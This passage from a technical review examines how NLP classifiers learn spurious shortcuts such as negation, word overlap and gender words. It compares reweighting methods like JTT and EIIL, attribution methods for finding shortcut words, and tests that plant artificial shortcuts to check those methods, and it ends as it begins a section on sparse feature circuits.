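| Not a contradiction, negation | 200 | 140 | 900 |
| Not a contradiction, no negation | 4,800 | 240 | 6,000 |

The rare third group makes up 2% of the data but 14% of the 1,000 errors. Counting each error six times adds five copies of it, so this group grows from 200 to 200 + 5 × 140 = 900 pairs. Before reweighting, 91% of the pairs with negation are contradictions, compared with 38% of the pairs without. Afterwards the shares are 70% and 50%, so negation predicts the label much less well, even though the reweighting uses no information about negation. A larger $\lambda$ can overcorrect. With $\lambda=20$, for example, the shares are 45% and 61%, which makes negation evidence against contradiction.

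On the real MultiNLI, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% with ordinary training to 72.6%, closing about half the gap to group DRO's 77.7%. Average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%. A related method that reselects the highest-loss examples at every step reached only 68.0% on the worst group, so JTT seems to benefit from choosing its error set early and keeping it unchanged.

The MultiNLI error set contained 67.1% of the worst group (neutral pairs with a negation word), but that group made up only 2.2% of the set, compared with 1.0% of the training data. Most of the extra weight therefore went to other pairs. These figures imply that the set held roughly 30% of all training pairs.

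Liu and colleagues also tested whether it matters which examples from each group are in the error set. They used Waterbirds, an image dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. When they replaced every photograph in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. JTT therefore seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups, as in the invented table, rather than by finding especially instructive examples.

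### Guessing the groups

If group proportions are what matter, one could try to recover the groups and use them in group DRO. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) do this by clustering. They train an ordinary model and cluster the examples of each class by their activations in its second-to-last layer, choosing the number of clusters automatically. They then use group DRO to minimise the loss on the worst cluster.

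They expect this to work because a model's answer depends only on its internal features, so if two kinds of example had the same distribution of features, the model would do equally well on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the two kinds are at least partly separable, though they may still be hard to cluster. On four image tasks, the method cut the worst subclass's error rate by 22% on average, compared with 51% when group DRO had the true subclasses. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, argue that a single set of features gives incomplete and noisy evidence. They combine the partitions found in several sets, and report better worst-group accuracy on seven benchmarks that include language tasks.

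*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduced EIIL, the method that did badly on digits whose colour was the genuine feature. EIIL starts with a reference model trained in the ordinary way and groups examples to which that model gives the same score. If the score reflected something genuine, the mix of labels within each group should be the same however the data is divided. EIIL searches for the division into two environments that most violates this rule. For a reference model that relied on negation alone, that division would put the pairs where negation suggests the correct label in one environment and the exceptions in the other. EIIL then trains a second model to do well in both environments.

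On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not, a fast version of the search separated the reference model's errors from its correct answers, the same division JTT uses. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for group DRO with true groups. EIIL depends heavily on the reference model having learned the wrong feature. When Creager and colleagues reduced the number of wrong labels in their digit dataset until shape predicted the label better than colour, a model trained the ordinary way learned shape and did well, while EIIL failed.

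### Keeping the shortcuts and voting cautiously

Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, don't try to remove shortcuts at all. They replace BERT's final layer with a mixture of experts, here ten small classifiers and a router that decides how much each one counts for a given input:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k}\pi_k(x)\,p^k(y\mid x).$$

A penalty during training pushes the router to send different inputs to different experts, in the hope that the experts come to rely on different features. At test time Honda and colleagues discard the router's weights, since nobody knows which features still work on new data. They either average the experts equally or choose the label whose *lowest* probability across the experts is highest:

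$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\,\min_k\,p^k(y\mid x).$$

Suppose one expert relies on word overlap and gives entailment a probability of 0.75, neutral 0.20 and contradiction 0.05, while another gives them 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 (invented figures). The average favours entailment over neutral, 0.425 to 0.40. The cautious rule compares each label's lowest probability (0.10, 0.20 and 0.05) and chooses neutral, because a high probability from one expert can't offset a very low one from another.

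They reran several rival methods with their published settings. They used only ordinary MultiNLI data to choose when to stop training and, for the shallow-model method, how far to anneal. Each figure is the mean of five runs:

| Method | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.4% | 55.2% (±4.2) |
| JTT | 80.7% | 57.3% (±2.2) |
| EIIL | 83.9% | 61.5% (±2.4) |
| Shallow model with confidence regularisation | 84.5% | 63.7% (±2.4) |
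| Experts, equal average | 83.0% | 63.6% (±5.7) |
| Experts, cautious rule | 81.0% | 67.2% (±4.6) |

The cautious rule has the best HANS score, but its lead over the shallow-model method is smaller than the variation between its runs, and it lowers the MultiNLI score by 3.4 points. A user could apply the rule only to unfamiliar data. The router's penalty can be computed without labels, and it rose from 0.017 on MultiNLI to 0.633 on HANS, so it might serve as a warning signal. However, HANS sentences come from a handful of templates, and the router would probably send similar inputs to the same experts regardless of the shortcuts.

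### Group labels return at the tuning stage

JTT's two-point gain in that table, over a noisy baseline, is much smaller than its original results would lead one to expect. Liu and colleagues chose when to stop training the first model and how large to make $\lambda$ by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a held-out set of examples that did have group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds. On a task of recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, where gender is the spurious cue, it fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. Both of the lower figures are below what ordinary training reached when it was also tuned with group labels. A small number of labels can be enough (119 validation photographs were on Waterbirds), but as Liu and colleagues point out, defining the groups requires knowing about the spurious correlation.

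This dependence is easy to overlook in comparisons. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) marks JTT as using validation group labels, but *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists it, with the scores that Liu and colleagues originally reported, among methods that use none. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that every method it compared, including those designed to work without group labels, used them to select the final model.

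Utama and colleagues write that they tuned on training data alone, but Honda and colleagues say the annealing setting was tuned on the challenge tests. The disagreement matters little for HANS, because the rerun without such tuning still scored 8.5 points above its baseline. On PAWS, a test of sentence pairs that share their words but often differ in meaning, the rerun scored 31.0%, below ordinary BERT's 36.7%.

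Some recent methods use no group labels at any stage. According to *NeuronTune* (2025), these should generally do somewhat worse than methods that use the labels, but *Let Samples Speak*, which clusters examples, reports comparable or superior worst-group accuracy. *ProME* (2026) infers its environments without group labels, then refits the final classifier on group-labelled validation data. Compared with refitting on group-balanced training data, this added 18.68 points on Waterbirds, where the smallest training group has 56 photographs, but only 1.83 on the celebrity photographs, where it has 1,387. The labelled validation data seems to help most when the training set has the fewest exceptions to the shortcut.

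### Errors that are not exceptions

A model can also get an example wrong because the example is hard or mislabelled. If annotators had mislabelled 500 of the pairs in the invented table that the first model now gets right, and the model still gave the true answers, all 500 would join the error set and make up a third of it. With $\lambda=6$, mislabelled pairs would then account for 17% of the weighted training data instead of 5%.

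Jo and colleagues measured this effect by flipping labels at random in the Waterbirds training set. AFR, which gives more weight to high-loss examples and retrains only the last layer, fell from 88.3% worst-group accuracy to 58.7% with 10% of labels flipped and 52.9% with 30%. Group DRO also fell, from 90.6% to 52.2%, even though it uses group labels. Their own method ignores the loss and favours training examples whose features resemble those of a small, correctly labelled reference set. It still scored 85.3% at 30% noise, but it needs group labels to build the reference set. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) had already described the underlying conflict, which is that methods for noisy labels rely on examples with small losses, while methods for group robustness rely on those with large losses.

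A less obvious problem is that hard examples can be scored as easy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) found that widely used difficulty scores largely track an example's spurious features. A pair that requires careful reading, but where the word "never" hints at the correct label, would count as easy and get less weight in training, even though the model might learn a lot from it.

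The opposite failure occurs when the first model makes no errors. An ordinary model can fit every photograph in the Waterbirds training set, which leaves JTT with nothing to reweight. Liu and colleagues therefore stop training the first model early. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes through the training data worked well, and stopping earlier or later gave worse results. Utama and colleagues reduce the problem by scoring only pairs that the shallow model has not trained on.

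### When exceptions are rare or absent

Ordinary BERT scored 61.5% on HANS in one of these studies and 55.2% in another, a difference almost as large as the gains the methods report. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* suggests that this is because pre-trained models learn slowly from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. MultiNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, and in only 727 of them the premise contains every word of the hypothesis without entailing it. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levels off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS keeps rising until around the tenth. With long training, BERT reached 62.5% on HANS, against 53.8% in earlier work. RoBERTa-large reached 77.1%, higher than every reweighting result above, without using a detector or a list of shortcuts.

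To check that the exceptions were responsible, the researchers deleted pairs without entailment from the training set, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. After they removed 6.4%, most pre-trained models did no better on HANS than random guessing. Deleting the same number of random pairs did not hurt performance. Some exceptions are also harder to learn from than others. The Quora dataset of question pairs contains 247 non-paraphrases made of exactly the same words, yet RoBERTa-large reached only 39.5% on the matching PAWS test. Even models trained directly on about 12,000 PAWS examples struggled to reach 90%, whereas models trained on HANS examples quickly reached 100% on HANS.

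Reweighting helps only if the training data already contains exceptions to the shortcut. If the third group in the invented table were empty, all 2,000 pairs with negation would be contradictions. Relying on negation would never lead the first model to mislabel them, and no value of $\lambda$ would change the proportion. A validation set from the same source would contain no exceptions either. The opening section showed that no training procedure can break this tie from the data alone. More information has to come from elsewhere, though it need not target a named shortcut. Training on related datasets at the same time also improved accuracy on the challenge sets, mainly by helping models generalise from the exceptions in their training data. If there were no exceptions, a developer would have to write or collect some, which usually requires knowing which shortcut they should contradict.

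### What still needs a name

Some gains in robustness are therefore possible without identifying a shortcut, and naming one can even lead to worse results. Utama and colleagues tested models trained on MultiNLI with confidence regularisation on four other NLI datasets. The version aimed at word overlap gained 0.4 points on average but lost about half a point on two of the datasets. The version with no named shortcut gained on all four, by 1.1 points on average. These differences are small, but large language models show a similar pattern. In *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025), an automatic method beat ordinary fine-tuning on both HANS and PAWS, while a method based on prior knowledge did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on PAWS.

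Identifying a shortcut first can help when the goal is to remove that particular one. Friedman and colleagues' named rules cut errors on added adjectives by more than twice as much as the method that had no information about the patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava, whose search is covered in a later section, report gains of up to 12.58 points on HANS from patterns they had first found and tested.

Checking a model for shortcuts also requires knowing which ones to look for. To find out what their shallow models had learned, Utama and colleagues split MultiNLI's development set with two hand-built detectors, one for word overlap and one for cues in the hypothesis. Apart from one that failed to train, the ten shallow models scored 79% to 85% where overlap gave the right answer and 56% to 59% where it didn't, with a similar gap for hypothesis cues. Utama and colleagues conceded that using prior knowledge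 might seem to go against the spirit of the method, but considered it necessary. HANS exists only because somebody had identified the overlap shortcut, so a better score on it is little evidence about shortcuts that nobody has thought to test. Worst-group accuracy has the same limitation because, as Li and colleagues point out, the attributes that people annotate may not be the ones a model uses.

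Creager and colleagues suggest using inferred groups to discover where a model fails. On Waterbirds, most of the birds on the "wrong" background ended up in the same inferred group, and a person looking through those photographs would soon notice the backgrounds. In MultiNLI's error set, where about one pair in 45 came from the worst group, the negation words would be much harder to notice.

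## Sentiment classification: ranking the words a model relies on

Someone reading a list of a model's errors still has to work out what they have in common. Attribution methods are more direct because they score how much each input word contributed to a prediction. If "Spielberg" scores highly in many film reviews, the name becomes a candidate shortcut, even if nobody had suspected it. Wang and colleagues built an early search method on this idea. It ranks words by the attention they receive in a BERT classifier, checks whether the same words matter in a second dataset, and replaces the remaining candidates with synonyms to see whether the model's accuracy changes.

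### From attention scores to a list of suspects

This search picked out "bread", among other words, in Amazon reviews of kitchenware. Customers mention bread when they praise a toaster and when they complain about a container that let it go stale, so the word shouldn't determine the label. The scores below are invented, but the steps are real.

BERT represents each word as a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer, mixing in information from the other words, weighted by attention scores. The classifier predicts the label from the list for a marker at the start of the text, so Wang and colleagues record the marker's attention score for each word in the last layer, averaged over that layer's parallel attention heads. They multiply this average by the model's probability for its predicted label, and make the result negative if that label is negative. If "bread" has an average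 attention score of 0.04 in a review that the model labels negative with a probability of 0.9, the word scores −0.036 in that review.

They then average each word's scores over the dataset and divide by the sum of all the words' averages, which gives the word's share $I_t$. Some very rare words get a large share by accident, so the final score includes a penalty:

$$\hat I_t=\log I_t-\frac{\lambda}{\log(1+c_t)},$$

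where $c_t$ is the number of times the word occurs and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose "bread" has a share of 0.0005 and occurs 300 times, while a misspelling has a share of 0.002 and occurs twice. With $\lambda=8$, "bread" loses 1.4 and ends at −9.0. The misspelling loses 7.3 and ends at −13.5, so "bread" now ranks higher despite its smaller share. (The logarithm exists only for words whose average has the same sign as the total. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they rank the others.)

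Both "bread" and "great" can score high, but the classifier is only supposed to use "great". Wang and colleagues therefore run the same model on a second dataset, such as electronics reviews, rescale both sets of scores to between 0 and 1, and subtract each word's second score from its first. If "bread" scores 0.73 on kitchenware and 0.33 on electronics, the difference is 0.40. "Great" might score 0.95 and 0.94, a difference of 0.01. Sorting by the difference moves "bread" up the list and "great" down.

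Some genuine words also matter in only one domain. "Delicious" is strong evidence about a restaurant but rarely appears in film reviews, so it would look just as suspicious as "bread". To separate genuine words from shortcuts, the search collects near-synonyms from word vectors and two knowledge bases, substitutes them into every sentence that contains the candidate, and measures the change in accuracy. If accuracy barely changes, the search treats the word as genuine and drops it from the candidates. In one real review of a bread container, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive. In another review, replacing "iPhone" with "ipod" changed the prediction from positive to negative.

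The assumption that genuine words survive such edits has some support. Ravuru and Srivastava used rewrites that kept the sentiment to test 13 word patterns strongly correlated with the label in two film-review datasets. BERT's probability for the associated label fell by less than one percentage point on average, and no pattern met their criterion for a shortcut. They had expected this, because the patterns consisted of sentiment words.

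The synonym test can still flag a word that isn't a shortcut or miss one that is. The edited bread review contains the ungrammatical phrase "keep loaf I made fresh", and a second "bread" later in the review is unchanged. BERT may have reacted to the odd wording instead of the missing word. A model that treats "loaf" exactly as it treats "bread" would not change its prediction, and the search would discard a real shortcut.

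### How many of the words were shortcuts

Wang and colleagues trained one model on film-review sentences from SST-2 and ran it on those sentences and on Yelp restaurant reviews. They trained another on 80,000 kitchenware reviews and ran it on kitchenware and electronics. Three annotators then saw each top-ranked word in several sentences and answered whether it determined the sentiment. If they judged that it didn't, the word counted as a shortcut. The table gives the share of shortcuts among the top 50 words:

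| Dataset | Attention ranking | After comparing datasets | After replacing with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon Kitchen | 78% | 100% | 100% |

On film reviews, attention alone is almost useless for finding shortcuts because it mainly finds genuine sentiment words such as "terrific" and "impeccable". The two filters raise the share of shortcuts among the words found to about a third. They also find words lower in the ranking, which the model attends to somewhat less, so the average importance of the confirmed SST-2 shortcuts falls from 0.96 to 0.85 on the 0-to-1 scale.

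Without such filters, ordinary sentiment words can be counted as shortcuts, as in *The Reliability Paradox*. Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five language models on eight datasets and called a prediction shortcut-driven if one of its three highest-scoring words also had a strong statistical association with the predicted label. By this measure, BERT used shortcuts in 88.9% of its SST-2 predictions. But their examples of shortcuts include "awesome" in "This is awesome!" and "tragic" in "This is tragic", so a large part of the 88.9% may simply be BERT relying on words that express sentiment.

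The annotators in the Amazon test answered a different question, whether a word determines the sentiment, and this makes the 100% look better than it is. Most words in any review don't determine the sentiment. "Utensils" and "Cuisinart" clearly don't, but the same might be true of 50 words drawn at random from the kitchenware reviews, and Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. The annotators' answers also don't show what the model does. The evidence for that comes from the attention scores and the synonym test.

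The Yelp figures have a further problem. The top shortcuts include "burgers", "patio" and "pancakes", but the model had learned only from film reviews, so it can't have learned a link between burgers and good ratings from restaurant labels. High attention to "burgers" might have another cause, such as the word being unusual in film reviews.

Wang and colleagues also tried their ranking on biographies, in a test that needed no annotators. The task was to tell surgeons from other physicians. Earlier researchers had removed nine in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that gender predicted occupation, and had listed 12 gender words, such as "she" and "mr.", that a good model should ignore. Six of these words were in the ranking's top ten, and nine were in the top 50. This is better evidence than the sentiment results, because the shortcut was known to be in the data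 and the list existed before the search. But it was an easy test, because the shortcut was strong and its words were very common.

### When the second dataset has the same shortcut

As Ravuru and Srivastava point out, comparing two datasets doesn't help if both contain the same shortcut. The two Amazon datasets are evidently very similar, since a model trained on kitchenware reviews labelled 98.2% of electronics reviews correctly, compared with 71.5% of film-review sentences. "Bought" and "Arrived" were among the most important words on kitchenware, but neither is in the published list of top shortcuts. Electronics customers probably use them in the same way, in which case the comparison would classify them as genuine.

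Choosing a more distant dataset reduces this risk, but it also makes more genuine sentiment words look specific to one domain. Film and restaurant reviews share fewer habits of wording, but also fewer words of praise. This may be one reason why the comparison alone reached only 4% on SST-2. Haraguchi and colleagues, whose search for NLI triggers was described in an earlier section, chose a second dataset that people had written to fool models. A shortcut is less likely to work on such a dataset, but few tasks have one.

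### Masking the words

Wang and colleagues then masked the shortcuts, either in the training data before retraining, or at test time, or both. They masked only words that annotators had confirmed, so the results show what the search achieves together with human checking. Masking in training had these effects on accuracy when the model moved to a new domain:

| Trained on | Tested on | No masking | Masked in training |
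|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Kitchenware | 87.43% | 87.72% |
| Films | Electronics | 84.30% | 84.13% |
| Kitchenware | Films | 71.45% | 72.82% |
| Kitchenware | Electronics | 98.22% | 98.60% |
| Electronics | Films | 73.05% | 74.08% |
| Electronics | Kitchenware | 98.79% | 98.79% |

The largest gain is 1.4 points, and one result is slightly worse. There are no repeated runs to show how much these figures vary by chance. Masking only at test time changed no result by more than about half a point. On kitchenware reviews that contained a shortcut, where one might expect the largest benefit, accuracy was already 99.15% and rose to 99.21% at best. The models either did not depend much on these words or found other words to use instead.

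The biographies gave a more dramatic result:

| Masking | Men | Women | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.02% | 99.50% | 5.48 | 97.46% |
| At test time | 92.28% | 96.36% | 4.08 | 94.84% |
| In training | 93.26% | 92.40% | 0.86 | 92.66% |
| Both | 94.46% | 99.06% | 4.60 | 97.34% |

Masking in training nearly closed the accuracy gap between men and women because accuracy fell by 7.1 points for women and only 0.8 for men. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the resulting model as fairer.

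Most of the gap remained when the words were masked in both training and testing, so they were not its main source. The remaining gap may exist because other wording in the biographies reveals gender, the search missed some gender words, or the men's biographies are harder to classify. The good result from masking only in training might come from a mismatch, since that model learned the task without "she" and "her" but was tested on biographies that contained them.

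### Planting a shortcut to check the scores

All of this depends on whether the importance scores reflect what the model does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they may not, and that people can train models whose attention scores mislead. When they replaced attention with integrated gradients, another attribution method, precision was similar, at 34% instead of 32% on SST-2 and 60% instead of 56% on Yelp. That doesn't show that either method is right, and attribution methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from SST-2 in which four methods explain one BERT prediction. The word "eastwood" gets the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from the fourth. A developer who suspected that the model relied on famous names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

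For an ordinary model, nobody knows the right answer. Bastings and colleagues created cases where they did know it, by planting a shortcut:

1. They added new examples to a real dataset, making it 20% larger. Each was a copy of a real text with artificial words inserted at random positions and a label that depended only on those words.
2. They trained one model on this mixture and another on the original data.
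3. They tested both models on texts that all contained the shortcut. The first model scored at least 99.7%, and the second scored 50%, no better than guessing. The first model must therefore have learned the planted rule.
4. They ran each attribution method on the first model and checked whether the planted words came out on top.

They planted three kinds of rule. In the simplest, a single artificial word decides the label. In the "context" version, the word decides the label only if a second artificial word is also present. In the "ordered pair" version, the label depends on which of two artificial words comes first, and neither word predicts it alone. Real reviews contain similar patterns, such as "3 out of 10", which almost certainly marks a review as negative even though "3" means little by itself.

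The methods they compared work as follows. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each of the numbers that represent a word, then combine these sensitivities into one score. Gradient times input first multiplies each sensitivity by the number itself. Integrated gradients addresses the problem that a confident model may hardly respond to small changes. It starts from a baseline $b$ that carries no information, moves towards the real text $x$ in $m$ steps, and averages the gradients along the way:

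$$\text{score}_i=(x_i-b_i)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right).$$

LIME hides random subsets of the words, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top on SST-2. The LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
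|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by length | 99% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| Gradient, by average | 41% | 44% | 42% | 28% | 23% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 58% | 31% | 100% | 76% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 58% | 71% | 100% | 87% | 71% |
| LIME | 98% | 88% | 77% | 100% | 84% | 85% |

No method is best in every case. The length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities) is clearly the best method for BERT, although other researchers had dismissed it as too crude because it can't show which label a word supports. However, it finds only half of the two-word shortcuts in the LSTM. Gradient times input scores perfectly on the LSTM's single-word shortcut but only 29% on BERT's.

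Small choices matter as much as the choice of method. Taking the average of the sensitivities instead of their length cuts BERT's score from 99% to 41%. In an invented example, a word with sensitivities of 0.6, −0.6 and 0.1 has a length of 0.85 but an average of only 0.03, because the large values cancel out. A word with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a higher average, 0.1, but a length of only 0.17. The choice of baseline matters just as much for integrated gradients, which finds 71% of the planted words on BERT's ordered pairs with a baseline of mask tokens but only 14% with padding tokens.

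Bastings and colleagues had argued in earlier work that attention is a poor explanation of a model's predictions, and they did not test the attention scores that Wang and colleagues used. But their results suggest that integrated gradients, which Wang and colleagues tried as an alternative, was not the best choice for BERT.

The planted rules were also unusually clean, because the artificial words were new to the dataset, each complete rule held without exception, and nothing else in the text helped predict the label. In a real review, words that are genuine evidence of sentiment can rank above a shortcut. Bastings and colleagues also knew which words to look for, so their scores measure whether a method ranks a known shortcut highly, but not whether someone who saw the ranking would recognise the shortcut.

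### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the recognition of shortcuts directly, though with images instead of text. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class. They also trained models that did not rely on these signals. They then compared the two kinds of model using attribution maps, which highlight the important parts of an image, and two other types of explanation.

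When the tag was in the image and the researchers knew about it, the maps usually highlighted it. The blur, which isn't a visible mark like the tag, was hard to detect even when they knew about it. The maps also produced false positives. On hand X-rays, maps from a model that ignored the tag still resembled a map of the tag alone, with similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61, where 1 means identical and two random images usually score well below 0.1.

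They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted signal was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. It was 3 among people who also saw explanations but had no warning about possible signals, so the explanations made people warier, but not enough to reject the model. The median was 2 only in the group that had been warned and saw scores for named concepts that included the planted signal.

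Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the explanations contain the information, but people can't see it. They also criticise the similarity scores, which were above 0.96 even for attribution maps made of pure noise. In place of a person, they trained a classifier to decide from an explanation whether the model relied on a planted signal. For each signal, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that didn't, and kept 30 of each for testing. On simple images of shapes, the classifier was right for 80% of attribution maps when the signal was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better on images from the affected class that did not contain the signal (84%, 90% and 86%).

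This shows that a shortcut can leave traces in a model's explanations even where the shortcut is absent. But the classifier learned to recognise those traces from 70 models that had the shortcut it was meant to detect, and a developer with one model and an unknown shortcut has no such training set.

The image results apply only partly to text. Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown signal by explaining images that did not contain it. But a search like Wang and colleagues' pools the scores from a whole dataset, so nobody has to pick the right example, and a shortcut word that occurs often enough will appear somewhere in the ranking. The false alarms are a more serious concern. So is the result for blur, since a review's style or tone isn't a visible mark either. People must also recognise the shortcut in the list. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance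 Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, tested whether people could recognise shortcuts in text. They planted adjectives, first names or pronouns in film reviews so that these words determined the training labels, and showed nine graduate students ten reviews that the model had misclassified. The students knew they were looking for words associated with a label and could try out their own texts on the model. Using integrated gradients, the students identified 31.6% of the planted words.

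### Tests on newer models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a shortcut much like the Spielberg example. They inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but putting the "negative" actor into positive test reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "positive" actor into negative ones cut it from 70% to 33%. When each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time, swapping the names still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

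Eshuijs and colleagues object to attention scores as a way of finding shortcuts because redundant information can distort them. An attention score also shows only where a head takes information from, and not how that information affects the prediction. Their own method, head-based token attribution, multiplies the two:

$$\text{score}_i=\sum_{h} A_{h,i}\cdot \text{LD}_{h,i}.$$

Here $A_{h,i}$ is the attention weight of head $h$ on word $i$, and $\text{LD}_{h,i}$ is how strongly the information the head would copy from that word favours one label over the other. The sum covers only the heads with a large effect on the output.

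To test it, they took 1,000 positive reviews, inserted either the planted name or a random one, and checked how well the scores separated the two. A method that gives every name a high score does badly on this test. Head-based attribution and LIME separated the names about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. Head-based attribution left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off, and it needs one run of the model per review, while LIME needs 3,000. Switching off the heads it identified reduced the average damage from swapped names from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point.

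These results come from one small model and one type of shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a model that does read the whole context may store its conclusion at the final full stop, which would then score highly without being a cue.

Work on larger models tends to judge attribution methods differently. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compares gradient-based methods on six large language models by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how much the prediction changes. Two of its new methods beat the established ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) varies this test by weakening words according to their scores instead of deleting them. Tests like these show whether the high-scoring words matter to the output, but not whether a method would find a shortcut among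 the genuine evidence, which also matters to the output.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. Xie applied attribution to features inside a language model (covered in the next section) and compared the scores with each feature's measured effect. The attribution methods agreed strongly with one another but poorly with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is little evidence that they are right. Attribution picked out the affected features fairly well when Xie inserted a sentiment cue into a text (AUC 0.79), but only at about chance level when Xie deleted one (AUC 0.52).

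The scores are safer to use as suggestions for what to edit. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses attribution to choose which words to change, then checks whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't. The failures it found often involved over-reliance on names and topical keywords. Because the evidence comes from the edit, a poor attribution method wastes effort but does not by itself produce a false finding.

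### Patterns that no single word contains

Word scores can only point to individual words, so a reader can miss shortcuts such as overlap and length. In a HANS example with the premise "The banker is in a tall building" and the hypothesis "The banker is tall", every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. If a model answers "entailment" because of this overlap, a perfectly accurate method would highlight all the shared words, and a reader would see nothing unusual. Length is also hard to spot, since every word adds to it equally. Bastings and colleagues left overlap and grammatical cues out of their tests for this reason, and doubt that a person could infer even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts. Looking at phrases doesn't solve the problem either, since, as Ravuru and Srivastava point out, no list of phrases can express a length threshold or a count of formatting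 marks.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues partly address this by also looking at the training data. For a given prediction, their method finds the training examples that influenced it most, or those the model represents most similarly to the input. It then highlights the words that made those examples influential. Training hypotheses in MultiNLI usually contain some words that are not in the premise, so highlights that fall mainly on shared words are a visible sign of overlap.

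They tested this on 1,000 HANS examples. With the best version, the top word in the retrieved training example appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis 80.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a random choice. The versions that used estimated influence instead of similarity reached about 39%. In the test with planted words in film reviews, students identified 47.0% of the words with an influence-based version, compared with 31.6% with integrated gradients. When they saw influential training reviews without highlighting, they found 3.7%, and most soon gave up. The students' percentages are rough because there were only nine students.

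The method also found patterns that Pezeshkpour and colleagues had not seen reported before. In a dataset of offensive tweets, these included "@", "!", "you" and "white". Masking "!" changed 7.6% of BERT's predictions for the tweets that contained it, and masking "you" changed 13.6%, while masking a random word changed 1.8%. Masking "white" had the largest effect, at 33.3%, but the list also included "trash", and "white trash" is an insult that the classifier should detect.

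In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, training examples that influenced the model's answers to questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" had the same structure. Pezeshkpour and colleagues reworded such questions as "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the model's answers changed. Rewording them as "Is X and Y the same?" should change no answers, but it changed 10%. The model handles these questions badly, but their structure doesn't favour either answer in the training data, so it isn't a shortcut in the sense of a pattern that predicts the label.

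The search for overlap worked because the examples came from HANS, a dataset other researchers had built to expose that shortcut. In another test, the method ranked a numerical rating such as "8/10" among the top five words for up to 99% of film reviews, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues had selected only reviews that contained such a rating. They say the biggest challenge for attribution-based searches is constructing a useful validation set.

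## Biographies: inspecting a classifier's internal features

Masking a list of gender words left most of the accuracy gap in Wang and colleagues' biographies, perhaps because first names or a mention of a husband also reveal gender. Any list of words will miss some of these clues. But many of these words may activate the same few units inside a language model, and a developer who found those units could switch them off.

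Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Because these data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, the reweighting methods described earlier would have had no examples to upweight.

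### Splitting an activation into features

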